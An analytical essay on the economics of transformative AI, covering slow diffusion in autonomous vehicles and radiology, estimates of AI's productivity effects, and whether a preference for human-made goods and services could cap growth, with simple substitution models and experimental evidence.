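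Technical limits caused most of the delay in self-driving cars. For decades no car could drive itself safely, whatever the law allowed, and the number of rides suggests that demand was not the main obstacle. The freeway ban is a legal barrier, but a technical failure prompted it, and a construction closure is the kind of rare situation that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had in mind. Law may matter more in the future, because a regulator can take a whole fleet off the freeway for what a few cars did, which nobody would do to human drivers.

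### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders report that by 2023 radiologists were regularly using AI tools and American regulators had approved around 200 algorithms. Yet there were too few radiologists. Job postings had been rising, and Ramani and Wang note that they reached a record in 2021. Five years after Hinton's prediction, radiologists were in greater demand than before. The 2023 figures are too early to test his ten-year estimate.

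Hinton's forecast was strictly about AI's ability, and limits on that ability were part of the problem. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders quote Kevin Fischer, who obtained one of the first approvals for machine learning in radiology. He says that radiologists reason with a three-dimensional model of the brain, can recognise a rare condition after seeing one example, and spend much of their time explaining findings to other doctors. Hospitals also differ so much that an algorithm may work in one and fail in another.

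Fischer doubted that even an algorithm able to replace radiologists could get through the American regulatory system. But he said no such algorithm existed, so regulators had not yet had to block one. Demand affected jobs more than it affected adoption. Training programmes had not kept pace with ageing populations, so hospitals could use AI and still need every radiologist they had. Radiology therefore offers Ramani and Wang a good example of automation falling short of replacement, but a poor example of institutions keeping AI out.

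### How fast AI itself is spreading

Individuals have adopted AI very quickly. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023. Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* reported the higher figure in October 2025, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* puts the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion. Businesses are further behind. The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) reports that less than a fifth of American firms use AI. Weekly user counts also include people who ask only one question a week, so they are a much better measure of how many people use AI than of how much they use it.

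Programmers rarely need a licence or a regulator's approval, so software is a useful place to look for AI's effects on output. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. These figures would be consistent if writing code made up about 36% of the work behind a release and the other 64% went no faster. Making the coding 2.8 times as fast would then make the whole process about 1.3 times as fast. This is only an illustration, since 180% is the top of a range, but it shows Baumol's mechanism operating within a single, lightly regulated industry.

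The wider economy has gained little so far. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), Jason Furman estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the accompanying stock-market boom. This increase comes from spending on AI rather than from using it to produce more. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

The studies that the World Bank reviews estimate that AI will add between 0.07 and about 1 percentage point a year to productivity growth over the next decade. These figures exclude the extra investment that higher productivity encourages. With that investment included, the highest estimate would add roughly 1.5 points to growth in output per worker, raising American growth from its usual 2% or so to about 3.5%. That would slightly exceed the historical ceiling, but most of the American studies assume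 a one-time boost that lasts about ten years.

Wide use of AI would not guarantee much faster growth. Ramani and Wang cite the economic historian Robert Fogel, who found that railways had little effect on growth because they were only somewhat better than canals and roads. They suspect the same is true of many uses of language models, such as customer service and marketing copy.

### The cases for fast and slow diffusion

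The best reason to expect AI to spread faster than earlier inventions is that much of what it needs is already in place. The World Bank estimates that electrification may eventually have added 0.9 percentage points a year to European productivity growth, but it took decades because companies had to redesign factories and build supporting infrastructure. Information technology spread faster and added about 0.5 percentage points in the United States. Users of AI software don't need to build new factories, and they can use it on computers and phones they already own.

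Competition may also weaken legal barriers. A government that keeps out a useful technology risks letting a rival profit from it, and most new reactors are being built in China while American regulators rewrite their rules. Similar pressure could open other sectors to AI. But the supersonic ban had stood for 53 years before the American government proposed to end it, and housing faces less foreign competition than energy or aviation because builders can't get planning permits from abroad.

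In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Arvind Narayanan debate a different obstacle. Narayanan, a computer scientist and co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, argues, as Ramani and Wang do, that AI must often learn on the job, so how fast it can learn depends on the outside world. This would hold even if every government welcomed AI. He expects economically transformative effects, but gradually over decades, with people's jobs shifting towards whatever AI cannot yet do.

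Narayanan would take it as strong evidence against a speed limit if skills learned in games and simulations carried over well to messier tasks, or if a small team built an agent that could reliably plan a wedding, however slowly and expensively. Ajeya Cotra, who expects faster change, thinks companies may achieve this largely through simulated training and use inside their own laboratories. She adds that the slowest adopters, such as medicine and law, determine when AI will have replaced *every* job, but not when its first explosive effects will appear. AI companies could apply their systems mainly to AI research, so that people in the rest of the economy notice little until late.

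Cotra's objection only partly holds for economic growth. A few fast-moving industries could raise the national average if their output substitutes for what slow industries produce, or if their research removes the obstacles elsewhere. Otherwise, the slow industries remain bottlenecks.

### Does slow diffusion cap growth or postpone it?

In Comin and Mestieri's model, slow diffusion delays faster growth. Comin and Mestieri assume that the technological frontier began advancing faster in 1765, but Western growth in the model does not pick up until about 1830 and reaches its full rate of 2% a year only around 1900. They also assume that non-Western countries eventually grow at that rate. Using technology less intensively leaves a country permanently poorer than it could be, but does not permanently slow its growth.

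Delay can still keep growth below 3% if AI brings a one-time gain. Suppose AI eventually doubles output per person, on top of ordinary growth of 2% a year. Annual growth would be about 9% if the doubling took ten years, just under 4% if it took forty, and about 3% if it took seventy. People would end up equally rich in each case, but in the slowest one AI would never count as transformative under Ramani and Wang's definition.

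If AI keeps improving, an economy that always runs twenty years behind the best available AI will, after the first twenty years, grow as fast as one that adopts everything at once. Slow diffusion then caps growth only if the delays keep lengthening, or if an essential sector stays closed while the others advance. Even a ban may only delay adoption, since a closed sector can reopen, as American skies may reopen to supersonic flight after more than half a century. But for a forecast that runs only to 2040, a delay that long has the same effect as a cap.

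## Preference for goods and services made by people

People may want some things because other people provide them, which would remain a hurdle for AI even if it were capable, cheap and legal everywhere. Ramani and Wang discuss the idea briefly in The Gradient, referring to something "one of us recently wrote". This was Ramani's *What would humans do in a world of super-AI?*, which The Economist published on 23 May 2023.

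### Ramani's thought experiment

Ramani assumes that AI is benevolent and controllable, that people can tell it apart from humans, that it is a very cheap tool nobody loves or worships, and that energy shortages do not limit its use. He admits these assumptions are heroic. If this AI had no body, people would keep working in construction, manufacturing and much of health care, perhaps under AI "chief executives". Ramani then supposes that robots can do the physical work too, and asks what people would still do.

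Some people would keep working for pleasure or prestige. In 1930 John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a century people would work less than 15 hours a week, because machines would meet their material needs. He also recognised that people have some desires they can satisfy only by feeling superior to others. Ramani thinks Keynes underestimated these desires, and notes that rich people increasingly work longer hours than poorer people. People would also keep playing and watching games. Interest in chess has grown since IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. People would probably keep control of politics too, partly because they see the outcome as legitimate when they take part and partly because they like having influence.

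Ramani uses the term "human premium" for cases where people have an advantage in providing a good or service. Someone may tell a journalist a secret that they would not tell a machine. Patients value the scarce time a carer or therapist spends with them. Artificial diamonds have the same molecular structure as mined ones, but sold for around 70% less by one estimate he cites. He suggests that a "made by a human" tag could become similarly desirable. He and Wang later added that much of the economy may already be social, since teachers motivate pupils as well as conveying facts, and managers spend their days negotiating and persuading.

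### What buyers want from a person

A buyer may prefer a human provider because the person does the job better, because human work is scarce and confers status, or because the buyer values the person's involvement in itself. AI that outperforms people removes the first reason but not the other two.

Chess is Ramani's clearest example of involvement. Spectators could watch stronger play between computers, but they choose to watch people. Politics is similar, because a citizen has not taken part if a machine predicts and casts their vote. Secrets are a weaker example, because people confide in other people only while they trust them more than machines. Machines could become better than people at keeping secrets, as at anything else.

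Diamonds are poor evidence for a premium on human labour, because nature makes the expensive ones. They do show that scarcity and origin matter, but a machine-made object with a limited run or a famous history might command a high price too. It is also unclear from the 70% discount how many buyers would switch if the gap widened. The broader point about status has more support. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* cites the economist Fred Hirsch, who argued in 1977 that as people get richer, a larger share of what they want is goods that mark their position relative to others.

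Care and therapy are the hardest cases to classify. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the best in the world, knew the patient perfectly and was available at any hour. He also doubts that parents would refuse a sick child better treatment because it lacked "the human touch". His argument is persuasive for diagnosis and treatment, but less so for sitting with a dying relative, which matters because somebody chose to be there.

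### How far the premium could slow growth

Ramani argues that if people will not accept machine-made substitutes, human work will take a growing share of spending, as in Baumol's account of bottlenecks, and measured growth "could even hit zero". A simple model shows what this requires. Let M be machine-made output, H human-made output and C the satisfaction that people get from both:

C = (0.5·M^r + 0.5·H^r)^(1/r), where r = (s − 1)/s

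Here s is the elasticity of substitution, or how readily buyers swap one good for the other. In this example, H stays at 1, because people and hours are limited, while M rises from 1 to 100. If s is 0.5, then r is −1 and C rises to 1/(0.5/100 + 0.5/1), or about 1.98. If s is 2, then r is 0.5 and C rises to (0.5 × 10 + 0.5)², or about 30. When prices reflect what an extra unit of each good adds to satisfaction, human work's share of spending is H^r/(M^r + H^r). At s = 1, the formula for C becomes the square root of M × H, and spending splits equally between the two goods.

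| Elasticity (s) | C when M = 100 | Human share of spending | C when M = 10,000 | Human share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 99% | 2.00 | 99.99% |
| 1 | 10 | 50% | 100 | 50% |
| 2 | 30 | 9% | 2,550 | 1% |

If s is 0.5, C cannot rise above 2 however much machines produce, so growth does eventually fall to zero. If s is 2, growth continues indefinitely. Ramani's claim therefore depends on the value of s, for which he gives examples but no estimate.

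Growth could surge at first even if s is low. Suppose M rises a hundredfold over 20 years, or about 26% a year. With s at 0.5, C grows by about 6% a year in the first decade and less than 1% in the second. Growth stays above the historical 3% ceiling for roughly eight years. People who lose other jobs could also move into human-made services and raise H. Doubling H would double the limit on C, but H can grow this way only until there are no more workers to move.

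Ramani also writes that if extremely powerful AI failed to speed up growth, this would suggest that the economy had already moved beyond material goods towards play, politics and human company. This conclusion follows within his thought experiment, which assumes away most other obstacles, but in the real economy clumsy robots or restrictive planning laws could produce the same slow growth.

### Do people pay more for human work?

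People rate work lower when they think AI made it. Raj, Berg and Seamans tested this for creative writing in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, using 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. Lewis (2026) summarises the paper in *Selling Advice*. Participants read samples written by ChatGPT, and disclosing AI authorship lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross, the business school that reported the work. The researchers changed only what participants believed about the author, so the results don't measure how good AI writing is, as Raj points out in PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*.

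Giving a rating costs nothing, however, and *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025) found that ratings can be a poor guide to spending. Abel and Johnson gave 654 Americans the first part of a short story by GPT-4. They told half the readers that AI had written it and let the others believe an acclaimed author had. Readers then stated how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes of typing they would do for it. A randomly drawn price decided whether they got the ending, so they had no reason to misstate its value to them.

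The AI label lowered readers' assessment of the story by 0.28 standard deviations, a clear effect. But the average offers of money differed by only 0.2 cents, or about 1%, and the offers of work by about 2%, both well within what chance could produce. About 37% of readers said they would pay more for human writing than for AI writing, but the label made almost no difference to their offers either.

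The gap between ratings and spending may be smaller than it looks. Across all readers, those who rated the story one standard deviation higher offered about 27% more. On that pattern, the AI label should have reduced offers by about 8%, or 1.3 cents, which a study of this size might miss. Readers also made their offers privately and halfway through the story, whereas someone choosing a book in a shop might avoid AI from the start, or pay extra for a human author partly so that others notice.

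Physical art gives the premium more support. In *What will be scarce?* (2026), Alex Imas, a University of Chicago economist and director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, describes an experiment with Graelin Mandel in which people bid for prints. They valued a human-made print 44% more when it was the only copy than when it was one of many. For an AI-made print, the increase was 21%. Imas concludes that AI makes a work feel reproducible however few copies exist. But the AI prints also gained value from being unique, so some of the demand for scarcity does not depend on a human artist. In another of his experiments, willingness to pay roughly doubled when people learned that others, chosen at random, could not have the same product, even though who made it had not changed.

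The premium may also depend on comparison with AI. In 2023 experiments summarised by Columbia Business School, participants valued human-made art more highly when they saw it beside art labelled as AI-made, but not when nothing referred to AI. Cheap AI art might therefore raise the premium by leading people to compare the two constantly, or people might get used to AI art.

None of these experiments measures s. To measure it, researchers would have to vary relative prices widely and observe how many buyers switch, for nursing and teaching as well as for stories and prints. Imas told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2026 that economists lack data on consumers' demand elasticities.

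### Will spending shift towards people?

Imas still thinks that human work will remain a substantial part of rich economies. He uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services whose value depends partly on a human having provided them, such as care, teaching, hospitality and crafts. His main argument is that people buy different things as they get richer. The two-good model leaves this out because it assumes that rich and poor people divide their spending in the same proportions. Imas cites Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who estimated in 2021 that rising incomes explain over 75% of past shifts between sectors, with changing prices explaining the rest. American households in the top fifth by income spend about 4.3 times as much as those in the bottom fifth, but the ratio is much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. If AI makes commodities cheap and people richer,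 he expects spending to shift toward services like these.

The economist Philip Trammell shows how far such a shift could go in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He supposes that people's satisfaction is

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is what machines provide and L is what people provide. The preference for people is mild, since machines can supply up to 10 units of satisfaction and human work at most 1. But hold L at 1 and let K grow. Human work takes about 9% of spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. People eventually have so much machine output that its value per unit falls faster than its quantity rises.

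Trammell nevertheless expects labour's share of income to approach zero eventually. Enjoying human company takes time, and as machine-made entertainment improves, people give up more by spending an evening at a concert. Some might not go even if the ticket were free. People could instead spend their money on other scarce things, such as land, historical artefacts and patented goods. Rich people can also compete for status by owning rocket companies, which need few workers once machines can build rockets.

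Trammell's most important objection is that the range of goods does not stay fixed. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend everything else on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones, and singers' share of spending stayed close to zero. Trammell also points to research by Joachim Hubmer on the United States, where richer households spend proportionally more on labour-intensive goods, but labour's share has fallen because new technology kept creating uses for capital. At the end of his 2023 article, Ramani allowed for this possibility, suggesting that AIs might one day create new goods that people want more than human company.

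Imas objects that singers are the wrong comparison. On Patel's podcast he gave the example of a doctor whose paperwork is done by machines, while patients still pay for a person to deliver the diagnosis and offer support. This is a fair correction, because the human part of an ordinary service can matter even if few people make a living by performing. But including such services makes the relational sector hard to measure. Imas counts nearly 50 million American jobs in it, including nurses and teachers, but employers also need these workers because no machine can yet do all their work. They are paid for both their competence and their human company, and only the company would keep its value if AI outperformed them. Rich households' spending is hard to interpret for the same reason, since parents may choose an expensive school because it teaches better.

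Restrepo accepts that people may keep many of these jobs, but denies that this would hold back growth. He calls work a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires that work to expand or become ever more valuable. He calls other work supplementary, because the economy can keep growing while the amount of it stays fixed and its value stays bounded. He suggests energy and science as bottlenecks, and hospitality and the arts as supplementary work. In his model, the economy automates every bottleneck as computing power expands. Output then grows with computing power, and labour's share of income falls towards zero because wages cannot exceed the cost of replicating the work by computer.

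This result depends on assuming that enough computing power can replicate any work or make up for the missing human touch. Ramani denies this for some goods. In the two-good model, human work would be a bottleneck in Restrepo's sense at all three values of s, because its price rises without limit as M grows. If machines could not replace that work, the economy in Restrepo's model could not automate it either. Restrepo's model therefore assumes, and does not show, that buyers will give up the human premium for a good enough machine.

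*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues, in reply to Restrepo, that humans "will indeed be missed", largely because someone must verify what machines produce and accept liability for it. That need could also slow growth, but it would exist even if nobody preferred human-made goods.

### Why a high wage share does not imply slow growth

Imas and Trammell disagree mainly about how income divides between workers and owners of capital, whereas Ramani and Wang define transformative AI by how fast total income per person grows. Growth can speed up without changing that division. In the row of the table where s is 1, people spend half their money on human work however much machines produce, yet C rises tenfold when M rises a hundredfold. If M grew by 20% a year, C would grow by nearly 10%, far above the 3% ceiling.

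Slow growth can also come with a low wage share. If H were beachfront land instead of human work, an elasticity of 0.5 would limit growth in the same way, but the income would go to landowners. Even when people pay for human performances, not all of the money reaches the performers. Trammell notes in the Forethought essay that arts, entertainment and recreation account for 1.1% of American GDP, while wages in the sector come to less than 0.6%. A few stars could also take most of the wages, so typical workers could earn little even if the labour share were large.

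A falling share does not necessarily make workers poorer either. In Restrepo's model, total wages end up higher than before AGI even as their share of income approaches zero, if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources.

Ramani has described a future in which human work and rapid growth coexist. In early 2025, he told Jasmine Sun in *builders vs. prigs (ft. arjun ramani)* that AI is superhuman at some things and much worse than people at others. He thinks this unevenness preserves a human advantage in some areas and lets people and AI gain by trading with each other. There could still be "a lot of growth", he said, especially from AI that does things people cannot do.
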